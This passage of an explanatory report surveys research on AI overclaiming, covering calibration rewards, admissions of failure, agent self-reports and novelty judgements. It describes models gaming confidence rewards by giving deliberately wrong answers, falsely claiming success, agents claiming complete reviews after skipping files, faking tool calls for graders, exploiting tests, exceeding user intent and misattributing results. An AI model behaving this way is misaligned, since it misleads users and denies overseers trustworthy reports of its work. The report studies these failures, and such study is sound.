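Damani and colleagues say that the right-or-wrong reward harms calibration. Calibration error on the training task fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but this improvement is misleading, because a model that answers 63% of questions correctly and states complete confidence every time has an error of exactly 0.37. On the other tests the model was right 53.9% of the time, and constant certainty would give an error of 0.46, which matches the measured error. Its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The model seems to have become more accurate on its training task but stopped expressing doubt.

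However, the model was already highly confident before reinforcement learning, though the figures imply that its average confidence was at most about 93%. On the other tests, most of the final error of 0.46 was present before the reward had any influence, so pretraining may have contributed more to it than the reward did. Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which initially well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, and in such models the reward would matter more.

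The combined reward lowered accuracy on the training task by 0.9 points, and the model's answers were 2.7 times as long, mostly because it discussed its uncertainty. When the researchers told it to skip that discussion, its answers were only slightly longer than the ordinary model's, and its calibration error was still 0.09. Changing the reward reduced calibration error much more than asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, which lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

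In a similar experiment on mathematics problems, the combined reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. On tests outside mathematics, accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the ordinary reward.

### Confidence rewards that a model can exploit

A developer who cares more about honesty than Damani and colleagues did might double the penalty for bad calibration. The reward becomes

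$$R=a-2(q-a)^2,$$

and an honest model earns p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 points on average by making an honest attempt. It could instead write an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence, and lose nothing.

Tan and colleagues found that models do learn this trick. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on questions with missing paragraphs, similar to those in the previous experiment. Compared with a right-or-wrong reward, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell from between 39% and 53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero. A model trained with this kind of reward might reply "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

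On another set of mathematics problems, however, the doubled penalty barely affected accuracy. With the penalty at its original weight, accuracy stayed close to that under the right-or-wrong reward on nearly all the tests.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that slightly favour overconfidence or underconfidence, but under which a model never gains by giving a deliberately wrong answer. A developer worried about false discoveries might prefer one that favours underconfidence. They describe accuracy under these rewards as largely similar to accuracy under ordinary training, but on the easier DeepMath problems, the reward that most favours underconfidence reduced accuracy from 53% to 33%.

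Honest estimates of success are lowest on open problems, so a badly weighted reward would discourage attempts on them most. The resulting model would be perfectly calibrated but would make fewer discoveries.

### Whether a model admits that it failed

A model that fails at a task can admit it, stop without comment, or claim success. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the Aletheia study, tested how training affects this choice. It used a puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. For example, the model could make 24 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 7 + 5 − 2.

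The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on examples that included admissions of failure. They then rewarded it only for solving puzzles. They repeated this second stage 20 times, changing only the order of the puzzles and the random sampling of the model's text.

The 20 resulting models were similar at solving puzzles, with success rates between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, compared with 68% before this stage, though half of the models admitted a larger share than the model they started from.

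This is evidence against a simple version of the training explanation, in which rewarding success steadily teaches a model to hide failure. In this experiment, how honest a model became depended largely on chance. The results were still bad for users of a model that happened to become less honest. Among the 20 small models, the share of failures falsely reported as successes ranged from 9% to 28%. Over 19 repetitions with a larger model of 7 billion parameters, it ranged from 2% to 59%.

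Very small changes caused such differences. In one test, the researchers kept the random choices fixed and changed only how the calculations were divided into batches, which changes the rounding errors. The share of failures admitted still ranged from 19% to 85%.

The same thing happened with a harmless phrase. The researchers taught models to write "Thanks for the question." without any rule for when to use it, and after further training the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Models may easily lose their honesty about failure simply because the reward doesn't depend on it.

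This makes other training experiments harder to interpret. Across the 20 small models, the share of failures admitted had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. If the results follow a normal distribution, two models trained in exactly the same way would differ by about 21 points on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two rewards, researchers would need to train about 56 models with each. An experiment that trains only one model with each reward could therefore easily give the wrong answer. If persuasiveness varies as much as honesty does, part of the effect that Wen and colleagues found could also be due to chance, though it is reassuring that all three of their experiments found an effect in the same direction.

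Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on puzzles it failed. In the small model, the standard deviation fell by half, but the average share of failures admitted didn't improve and the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In the larger model, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, silent endings fell from 21% to 2%, and the share of puzzles solved rose by 7 percentage points.

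The penalty helps only if the model was honest to begin with. Developers can also reward a model directly for admitting failure. In the team's programming experiments, this worked as long as the model still sometimes did so, because the reward can only strengthen behavior that still occurs. Smaller tests on Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the same large variation, so the problem isn't universal.

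### Rewarding a model for giving up

Another remedy is to give a model partial credit for recognising that it can't do a task. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error, and an amount c between 0 and 1 for giving up. In theory, a model should then attempt a problem only when its chance of success is greater than c.

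With a standard training method and c = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B instead learned to give up on every training problem. Che and colleagues had predicted this kind of collapse, because a model that almost never answers gets almost no push to start again. Arora and colleagues avoided it by training the model to maximise

$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E),$$

where p_S is its probability of success and p_E its probability of an error. The first term rewards success, and the second rewards anything other than an error. The logarithms keep success from disappearing. In the simplest case, the push towards an outcome with probability p is p(1 − p) under the standard method, but 1 − p with a logarithm. For an outcome that happens once in 10,000 tries, the push is 10,000 times stronger. The model must still succeed occasionally during training, because otherwise it has no successful attempts to learn from.

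They trained Qwen3-4B this way and tested it on three years of a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. The model got 79.1% of the problems wrong in its boldest setting and 8.9% wrong in its most cautious one, where its success rate fell by 3.1 points.

If the bold version tried every problem, it solved about 21% of them, and the cautious version solved about one-seventh fewer. But the cautious version's answers were much more reliable. It would have answered about 27% of the problems and got two-thirds of those right, compared with one in five for the bold version. Someone who has to check every proof by hand would probably prefer the cautious version, while a company looking for one spectacular result might prefer the bold one and check more wrong answers.

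The two versions are one model given different instructions. Training paired the instruction "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" with a high reward for giving up, and the boldest instruction with no reward for giving up. The 70-point difference in errors is therefore the combined effect of the reward and the instruction.

Arora and colleagues also trained a separate model with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward and no instruction about caution. Its working notes contain remarks such as "Given the time constraints, I'll guess", followed by a definite answer. A user who reads only the answer can't tell that it was a guess. In such cases the model had written down the evidence that its claim was too strong, but the reward did not encourage it to mention this in the answer.

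A model can become more cautious without succeeding less often. In the game Minesweeper, a player uncovers squares on a grid while trying to avoid hidden mines. Arora and colleagues gave one model credit only for finishing the board, and gave a second model half credit for surviving without finishing. The second model hit mines in 6% of games, compared with 17% for the first, and finished 77% of the boards, compared with 67%. The first model made most of its mistakes late in the game, when only a reckless move could still win.

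The researchers didn't test programming agents or other long tasks because these required too much computing power. They also point out that it can be hard to specify how a model should give up. A model that fails to prove a theorem may still have found a useful lemma, and a reward for saying "I don't know" could lead it to withhold that lemma.

### Training on judged novelty

None of these experiments rewarded a model for appearing to have made a discovery, so they don't isolate the effect central to the thesis. Kale and colleagues came closer by training a model to write research ideas that a reward model predicted other researchers would cite. But a rising reward can't show that the ideas are getting better, because the model is learning to adjust the same text that the reward model scores.

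Experts would have to compare ideas from before and after training without knowing which were which. Even their ratings might not be enough, because in the Stanford study of research proposals, reviewers overrated a language model's ideas until somebody carried them out. A convincing experiment would also have researchers carry out a random sample of the ideas from each stage. If the reward and the reviewers' initial ratings rose but the results did not improve, training would have taught the model to produce apparent insight.

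A cheaper experiment could use the mixture of new theorems and obscure old ones proposed earlier for testing readers, but have a model search the literature and write the announcements. A judge who reads only the announcement would set the reward for some copies of the model, and a judge who also knows whether the theorem is new would set it for the others. If the first group called old theorems new more often, despite having the same chance to find the earlier papers, the reward would be the likely cause. Each group would need dozens of separately trained copies, because honesty can vary so much between identical training runs.

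### From short questions to research claims

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the systems behind the famous announcements. Larger, more capable models may be better at recognising their own mistakes, but also at hiding them from readers. Feng and colleagues tested a model with 32 billion parameters. The share of failures it admitted varied widely across eight repetitions, but so did its ability to solve puzzles, so the result is weaker evidence about honesty in particular.

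Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of humanlike misbehaviour in AI systems need stronger evidence before anyone relies on them for critical safety decisions. Fluri, a co-author, was one of the critics who found the cut-off passages. The case of the cut-off passages supports the paper's argument, since other researchers found the flaw only when they examined the code.

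The tasks are also much narrower than research. Each has one correct answer, so the experiments test only the first part of a breakthrough claim, that the result is correct. A model could learn to express less confidence in its arithmetic and still claim that every theorem it proves is new. Damani and colleagues provide the best evidence about whether the effects of training carry over to other tasks. After training on one kind of question, the model's confidence on six other tests was less accurate with the ordinary reward and more accurate with the combined one. Even with the combined reward, the calibration error on those tests was seven times as large as on the training task. A model trained to be honest about competition problems may therefore be somewhat more honest about research, but developers shouldn't expect it to be nearly as reliable there.

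The form of the claim also differs. In the confidence experiments, the model reports a number, which is easy to score, whereas a research announcement conveys confidence through its title, its choice of comparisons and what it leaves out. A model could report a 40% chance that its result is new and still write an abstract that makes the result sound like a landmark. None of these rewards would penalise that abstract, which is probably what readers would remember.

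## What deployed models and research agents report about their own work

Researchers can't change how a released model was rewarded in training, but they can measure how often it exaggerates. This shows whether the systems people use overclaim, but not why. The most precise of these measurements tests whether an agent did the work it says it did, and doesn't involve discoveries.

### Reviews that skipped files

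OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, gives an agent a folder of files to review and compares its final report with a log of the files it opened. Of the five tasks, one is to vet a collection of mathematical proofs, one is to turn a software team's backlog into a plan, and three are to look for problems in code. In every task, all the files could fit in the model's context window at once, so a lack of space can't explain a skipped file. The prompts asked the agent to describe the scope of its review and put no pressure on it to lie.

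The researchers counted a file as opened if the log contained even one line found only in that file. By this generous standard, agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%. A language model then sorted those runs by whether the agent had disclosed that it skipped files. The table gives the results for six of the twelve models, and its last three columns cover only the runs that skipped a file.

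| Model | Skipped a file | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

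Smyth's team calls a report misleading if it claims that the review was complete or fails to mention that it wasn't. Reports were misleading in 80% of the incomplete runs. Only the explicit claims are overclaims in the strict sense. Grok 4.6 did best by that measure, although its reports would usually still have left users with the false impression that the review was complete.

Within the Claude and GPT families, stronger models were no more likely than weaker ones to disclose that they had skipped a file. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed to have reviewed everything about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

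Some agents can delegate parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited this. Delegation made agents more likely to open every file. But when Claude agents still missed some, their reports were misleading more often with subagents than without. This may be because the main agent repeats what its subagents tell it. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". When GPT agents missed files, their reports were nearly always misleading, with or without subagents.

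Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where defects were harder to spot. Admitting a gap warns the user to look again, but it doesn't mean the review was better.

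Agents didn't reliably show the behaviour on simpler folders, so the researchers made the folders more laborious, mostly by trial and error with Claude Opus. The 80% figure therefore isn't an estimate for everyday work. The method also depends on accurate logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It found clear evidence that the agents, which expected a grader to read their transcripts, had faked tool calls in at least 96 of them.

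### False success in the developers' own tests

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Both companies therefore treat overclaiming as a real problem and measure it.

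According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI found many of GPT-5.6's faults through "deployment simulation", in which researchers take real conversations with an older model and have the new one answer instead. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes lied to users and misbehaved more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI described the absolute number of cases as low. In OpenAI's separate tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 was also more likely to go beyond what the user intended.

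A low rate in deployment simulation is compatible with 80% on OverclaimBench. Deployment simulation counts misbehaviour among all sorts of requests, many of them easy, while the 80% covers only laborious tasks on which the agent had something to admit. The denominator also matters in a study of 20,574 coding sessions, where inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes, not of all sessions.

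The trend may since have reversed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't show that overclaiming fell by half. The card also warns that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning notes. If the flags depend partly on those notes, some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that became harder to see.

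Instructions can also affect how often a model exploits a test. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes coding problems that a model can pass only by exploiting the test. Mythos Preview exploited the test on 37.5% of the problems, and on 20% when the prompt told it not to.

OpenAI gave the most direct statement about causes when it explained why o3, an older model, also made false claims about its own actions. It blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. This is what the training explanation predicts, and OpenAI could inspect the training. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models were released after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. The remedy may have been too narrow, or the graders may not have been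 the whole cause.

Smyth and colleagues suggest another way training could have this effect without fooling any grader. If training tasks are easy enough that a model always does the work it reports, training never rewards doing the work separately from claiming to have done it. A model that has learned only to make the claim will still do the work it reports until it meets a tedious task. The researchers present both accounts as possibilities and tested neither.

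### Numbers from the wrong experiment

A research agent designs experiments, runs them and writes a paper, and most readers of the paper never see the files behind it. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), researchers gave agents open-ended machine learning problems and told them, "Do not use synthetic results or generate any fake data." Coding agents still produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases the researchers inspected. That figure is for models from early 2025, and it doesn't separate invented numbers from experiments that were invalid for other reasons.

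Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried to separate different kinds of unsupported numbers in a newer benchmark, Into the Unknown. Nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. An LLM judge reviewed the integrity of all 135 papers before considering their merits, and only 21 passed the integrity check.

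Most of the papers' failures were mismatches between the text and the work. Blatant cheating, such as typing the desired results into the code, was rare. Alfaqeeh's team labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run.

In an invented example, a paper reports that a new method is 91% accurate on medical images, but the agent's files show that it scored 91% on photographs of animals and 84% on the medical images. A checker that only searches the files for "91" will find it and approve the claim. In the labelled sample, this kind of search accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. The team's program, which also tests whether the surrounding text points to the right result, was correct for 78 of the 85 claims it certified. It left most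 claims uncertified, but human annotators could trace most of those too, so the lack of certification is poor evidence of misconduct.

Misattribution may simply be an error. An agent with thousands of results in its files could easily copy one from the wrong line, and people make similar mistakes. Psychologists who automatically checked about 250,000 reported statistics found at least one inconsistency in roughly half the papers. But careless errors should make an agent's method look worse about as often as they make it look better, so carelessness would be an unlikely explanation if nearly all the misplaced numbers favored the method.

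Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe one case study in which agents' errors did make their results look better. The agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely disclosed this selection, although their logs show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the researchers removed the selection that broke the rules. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, and the poor disclosure is hard to excuse because the agents knew about the selection.

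The number of failures also depends on which model is judging. When Alfaqeeh's team had a different model grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions, it passed twice as many as the official judge. Both models ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single failure rate.

### Evidence that doesn't change the answer

Even an agent that reports its numbers correctly may draw conclusions that don't depend on them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes agents working on chemistry laboratory problems, such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the researchers annotated every step of 619 tasks. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made an untested claim in 53%. They revised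 a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26%.

These figures sound worse than they are. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflows (82% of tasks), where a result may have little bearing on the next step, and least often in tasks built around testing a hypothesis (60%). Some of the other 74% of tasks may not have produced any contrary evidence, so the 26% figure doesn't show that agents resisted refutation in all of them. The team also hadn't yet tested agents built on reasoning models, which most leading systems now use.

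*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) provides a cleaner test by editing the data. Agents answered questions about cells and genes from the original data, from data without the evidence for the official answer, and from data with that evidence reversed. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the order, changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They noticed it was missing but often kept the same answer, and they often did so when the evidence was reversed too.

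An agent might keep its answer because it remembers the correct one from training. It would still be overclaiming if it presented that answer as a finding from data that no longer supported it.

In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that planned their own work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence to new hypotheses without ever stating a belief and updating it. When a protocol required them to record each change of belief and the evidence for it, they completed the whole cycle, including the belief updates.

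### Agents that gave up their marketable claims

The evidence so far suggests that agents claim more than their work supports, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw something different in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

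Before the experiment, seven of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to cherry-pick results or manipulate the statistics, and four expected false reports of success. The team found no significant case of either in the final papers. The agents began with marketable claims and abandoned them as the evidence came in. One planned to report that training a trait into a language model also changes behaviour outside the training, but dropped the claim when an early test found no effect. It later compared its method with a rival method on equal training budgets, and the result overturned its new headline claim. The other agent was writing up a negative result when a repeat of the experiment seemed to reverse it. The agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

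Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honest negative finding. The researchers had told the main agent to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five cases in which they misreported or invented results.

A negative result can still be an overclaim. Viet Nguyen, one of the human reviewers, objected that an agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals from inside a model and concluding that no such signal could work. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and exaggerated how thoroughly they had refuted them. Both agents also cited a lenient automatic reviewer's recommendation to accept an early draft, although the other reviewers had been much more critical.

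The conditions favoured honesty about positive results. Automatic reviewers criticised draft after draft, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents usually narrowed their claims and added caveats in response. They also had to submit a paper, so once their experiments had failed, a negative paper was the only honest one they could write. Kirgis and colleagues completed only five runs, including two pilots. These show that current agents can give up an attractive claim, but there are too few to show how often they do.

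The agents on OverclaimBench had no reviewers, and their false claims were about effort, which a reader of the report can't see. The research agents' claims were about results that their critics could question. This might explain the contrast, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

### New questions described as old

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that models are slow to call other people's ideas new, the opposite of what we would expect if training had taught them to advertise novelty. He drew 40 questions from highly rated papers at a 2026 conference on language models. The papers came out after the models were trained, and he excluded them from the models' searches, so the right answer was that nobody had studied the question.

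A researcher about to start a project first asked each model whether anyone had already studied the question. In a fresh session, the model received the papers it had found and had to answer yes or no.

| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |
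| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |

The 8% figure doesn't mean that Astra told the other 92% of researchers that somebody had already done their project. The models' ordinary answers usually granted that the question was open, but said that related work had done most of it. That would be fair if the related work came close, but it usually didn't. The models made 43 claims that an earlier paper nearly answered the question, and an independent check by another AI found 34 of them wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the models themselves rejected 31 of those 34.

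The closest paper seems to prompt the hedging, which general caution can't explain. When an earlier study did exist and the model had it at hand, the six models said so plainly in 88% to 100% of cases. In another set of open questions, replacing the closest paper with one that only shared the topic reduced hedged answers from 61% to 33%, although the models nearly always classified the questions as open either way.

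Zyskind also gave 22 models the same questions and papers. More capable models judged the questions more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgements and their ordinary answers (a correlation of 0.81). Part of this correlation is automatic, because a model that wrongly judges that open questions have already been studied has fewer correct judgements to withhold. Still, it shows that models haven't outgrown the hedging.

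AI models labelled the answers, and most of the questions concern machine learning. Zyskind also used AI models in place of human readers. These models advised the researcher to explain what was new about the project in 84% of cases after a hedged answer and 23% after a plain one, but they almost never advised dropping the project. It is unknown whether hedging discourages actual researchers.

Automatic novelty checks can be even stricter. Liu and colleagues tested seven, and the one from the Stanford study of research proposals rejected 96% of the ideas that human researchers later developed. It also rejected 359 of 380 disguised papers after the team had removed the originals from the literature it could search, so it was mostly rejecting them for some reason other than copying. Another check, CoI-Agent, used the same language model to judge novelty but rejected only 3.8% of the later-developed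 ideas. The procedure built around a model can therefore affect the rejection rate far more than the model's own tendencies do.

This is hard to reconcile with Gupta and Pruthi's report that the Stanford check removed about 1% of proposals in its original use. Liu's team ran the check with a newer model and supplied papers chosen for their similarity to each idea, and either change could have made it stricter.

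Models tend to hedge, so they are an unlikely source for the boldest novelty claims. Someone who asks Astra whether a question is open will probably get a cautious answer, and would have to leave out the caveats to announce a breakthrough. But Zyskind asked about other people's questions, and a model might describe a theorem it had just proved differently.

### Could one reward produce both habits?

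Together, the studies suggest that models overstate their own success, especially in parts of the work nobody can see, and understate the novelty of others' ideas. No study has traced both tendencies to one reward, so any single explanation for them is conjecture.

One possibility is that training rewards claims a grader won't refute. Take the earlier scoring rule, under which a claim earns 1 point if it stands and costs 9 if somebody refutes it, and add half a point for any qualified answer. Suppose an agent has skipped some files and claims a complete review. A grader who reads only the final report might catch this 2% of the time, so the false claim earns an average of

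$$0.98\times 1-0.02\times 9=0.80.$$

The agent does better by making the claim than by admitting the gap. Now suppose a model is 80% sure that a researcher's question is open. If it is wrong, the grader finds the earlier paper half the time, so a plain "yes, it's open" has a 10% chance of being refuted and earns

$$0.90\times 1-0.10\times 9=0.$$

Here the qualified answer does better. The same rule rewards a statement that the agent's own log contradicts, because almost nothing in the report can refute it, and discourages a probably true statement that a single paper could refute. The rule also fits the models' readiness to say that a question has been studied, since they can point to a paper on it.

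But the rule doesn't fit every case. With these numbers, a plain answer is the better choice whenever the model estimates less than a 10% chance of earlier work. In a larger set of questions, Zyskind found 210 cases in which models put the chance at 10% or less. In 127 of them, the ordinary answer still suggested that earlier work had answered some or all of the question. A harsher penalty would lower the threshold, or a habit learned in training on uncertain questions might have spread to easy ones. Because either could explain the exceptions, the theory is hard to refute.

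Another conjecture is that training rewards the appearance of diligence. A report that covers every file looks diligent, and so does an answer that finds several closely related papers. On this view, the hedging is itself a kind of overclaim, because the model exaggerates what its search found. The many false claims that a paper nearly answers the question fit this conjecture. So does a result from Astra, which said plainly that the question was open in 30% of answers when given a list of the papers it had previously found, compared with 8% when it searched for itself. However, supplying the list made little difference for the two strongest Claude models.

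Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that training on human preferences pulls a model's answers towards what its raters find familiar. This might explain why new ideas sound old, but it wouldn't lead an agent to say it had read a file it never opened.

Some evidence counts against a shared cause for the two habits. Hedging about novelty increased with capability, while misleading reports on OverclaimBench didn't. Both habits also respond to changes made after training. When Zyskind used a template to build each answer from the model's own yes-or-no judgement and its checks of the cited papers, Astra's rate of plain statements rose from 8% to 95%.

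Researchers could give a model the mixture of new and obscure old theorems proposed earlier, and tell it either that a theorem is its own result from an earlier session or that a stranger wrote it. If the model calls a theorem new more readily when it believes the work is its own, it favours its own discoveries. If it hedges equally in both cases, the contrast is between claims about work nobody can see and claims about a literature anyone can search. To connect either result to training, researchers would have to repeat the test on copies of the model trained with different graders.

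## The incentives of the people who announce AI discoveries

Research agents often exaggerate their own work, but an OpenAI executive wrote the October 2025 post that presented the results of GPT-5's literature search as ten discoveries. One explanation for overclaims like his is that people and companies gain from announcing discoveries. Testing this explanation requires knowing what announcers gain from exaggerating that they wouldn't gain from an accurate announcement, and whether AI companies exaggerate more than others who publicise research.

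### What announcers gain and lose

The best-documented gain is attention. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026, and outlets including the BBC and the Belgian newspaper Le Soir reported it. Two days later, an anonymous Belgian researcher complained in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that uninformed readers would remember only that an AI model had "conquered" the problem. The title page of OpenAI's paper lists "OPENAI" as the sole author, which doesn't distinguish the staff's work from the agents' work.

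Companies also act as if credit for being first is valuable. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that OpenAI's announcement came hours after Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released their work on related equations. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, Buckmaster accused OpenAI of pressuring him not to credit Alpöge, who works for its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI denied his allegations. The timing suggests a race, but a company with a finished proof has little reason to delay announcing it even without one.

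The effect of these announcements on investment is an inference. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, told the news agency AFP that the main labs were in "a competition to the death" and were using mathematics to attract investors. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) quotes him and notes that several AI companies were moving towards stock market listings at the time. This makes the motive plausible, but Harris was giving an opinion and didn't show that any investor had paid more for a company because of a theorem. The effect on recruitment is also an inference. Companies have hired mathematicians by offering high salaries and access to computing power, but the announcements may have had little to do with it.

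The documented losses from overclaiming are small. Kevin Weil deleted his post about the Erdős problems and admitted his mistake. Sakana apologised for its false speed-ups, and OpenAI reworded a press release in August 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts in October. No published account of these corrections describes a company losing a customer or an investor as a result. The loss of trust may be more serious, but it is hard to observe because a mathematician who stops reading a company's papers leaves no record.

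Announcing a result brings most of these gains, even without exaggeration. OpenAI described its Navier–Stokes result accurately and still got worldwide coverage. An accurate post in October 2025 would have said that GPT-5 had found ten old papers, and few people outside mathematics would have cared. People are therefore probably most tempted to exaggerate when the result is modest.

### Exaggeration before AI

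Universities were exaggerating their research long before language models existed. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Petroc Sumner and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. In 40% of the releases, the health advice was more direct than in the paper. A third exaggerated causal claims, and 36% overstated what animal studies mean for people.

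When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. Journalists may have copied the releases, or the scientists may have oversold their findings to both press officers and journalists. Either way, much of the exaggeration predated the news coverage.

Sumner's team found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more news coverage than accurate ones, which complicates the explanation that people exaggerate announcements because they are rewarded for it. Press officers may exaggerate out of habit, or because they wrongly believe it brings coverage. If exaggeration doesn't get AI companies more coverage either, they could stop and lose little.

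Exaggeration can also spread without anyone intending it. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled a population of laboratories that compete to publish. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, publishes the ones it appears to confirm, and chooses how much effort to put into avoiding mistakes. Its chance of confirming a false hypothesis is

$$\alpha=\frac{W}{1+(1-W)\,e},$$

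where W is its chance of confirming a true one and e is its effort. Effort also slows it down, so a laboratory completes 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e studies per round.

Suppose that laboratories confirm 80% of true hypotheses (W = 0.8) and that one hypothesis in ten is true. A careful laboratory with an effort of 75 confirms 5% of false hypotheses and publishes about 0.08 findings per round, of which 36% are false. A careless one with an effort of 1 confirms 67% of false hypotheses and publishes about 0.68 findings per round, of which 88% are false. The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as much, so if new laboratories copy the methods of the most productive ones, carelessness spreads. Smaldino and McElreath found that having laboratories repeat one another's studies slowed this spread but didn't stop it.

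The model fits AI announcements only loosely. A proof assistant can block false theorems, so selection would act instead on claims of novelty and importance. There are also only a few large AI companies, and they aren't replaced every few years. Selection would more likely work through imitation, with press teams copying the posts that attracted the most attention.

In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks the claims in a machine-learning paper's abstract and introduction against the evidence in the rest of the paper. It scores each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). They collected 10,641 claims from 872 papers submitted to two leading conferences, and eight language models scored them, both with and without the papers' peer reviews. Two human experts rated 30 claims each, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62, where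 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

This is close to a direct measure of overclaiming, because a claim can get a high score without being false. But it doesn't estimate how common overclaiming is, because the team used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, which may exclude many papers whose evidence is in dispute. The system also examines only the paper itself, so it can't detect a claim of novelty that an older paper contradicts. James and colleagues blame the pressure to publish quickly, but they didn't compare authors under more and less pressure.

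### Whether AI announcements are worse

Nobody seems to have measured exaggeration in AI announcements and ordinary press releases in the same way, so it isn't known whether AI companies exaggerate more often per announcement. The cases described earlier can't settle this, because many of them became famous for their mistakes. For a fair comparison, the same experts would need to check every discovery that AI companies announced in one year, and every mathematics press release from a group of universities, against the underlying work.

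There is much better evidence that claims have become more frequent. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, had a language model read all 32,944 mathematics preprints posted to the main public server between 1 March and 20 August 2026. In March, 73 papers credited AI with a substantive mathematical contribution, such as constructing a proof. In the first 20 days of August, 632 did, about 13 times as many per day. If 5% of such papers overclaimed in both periods, the number that overclaimed would have risen from about four to about 32 without anyone becoming less honest. Some of the increase may come from more authors disclosing their use of AI, and the team was still checking the language model's answers by hand.

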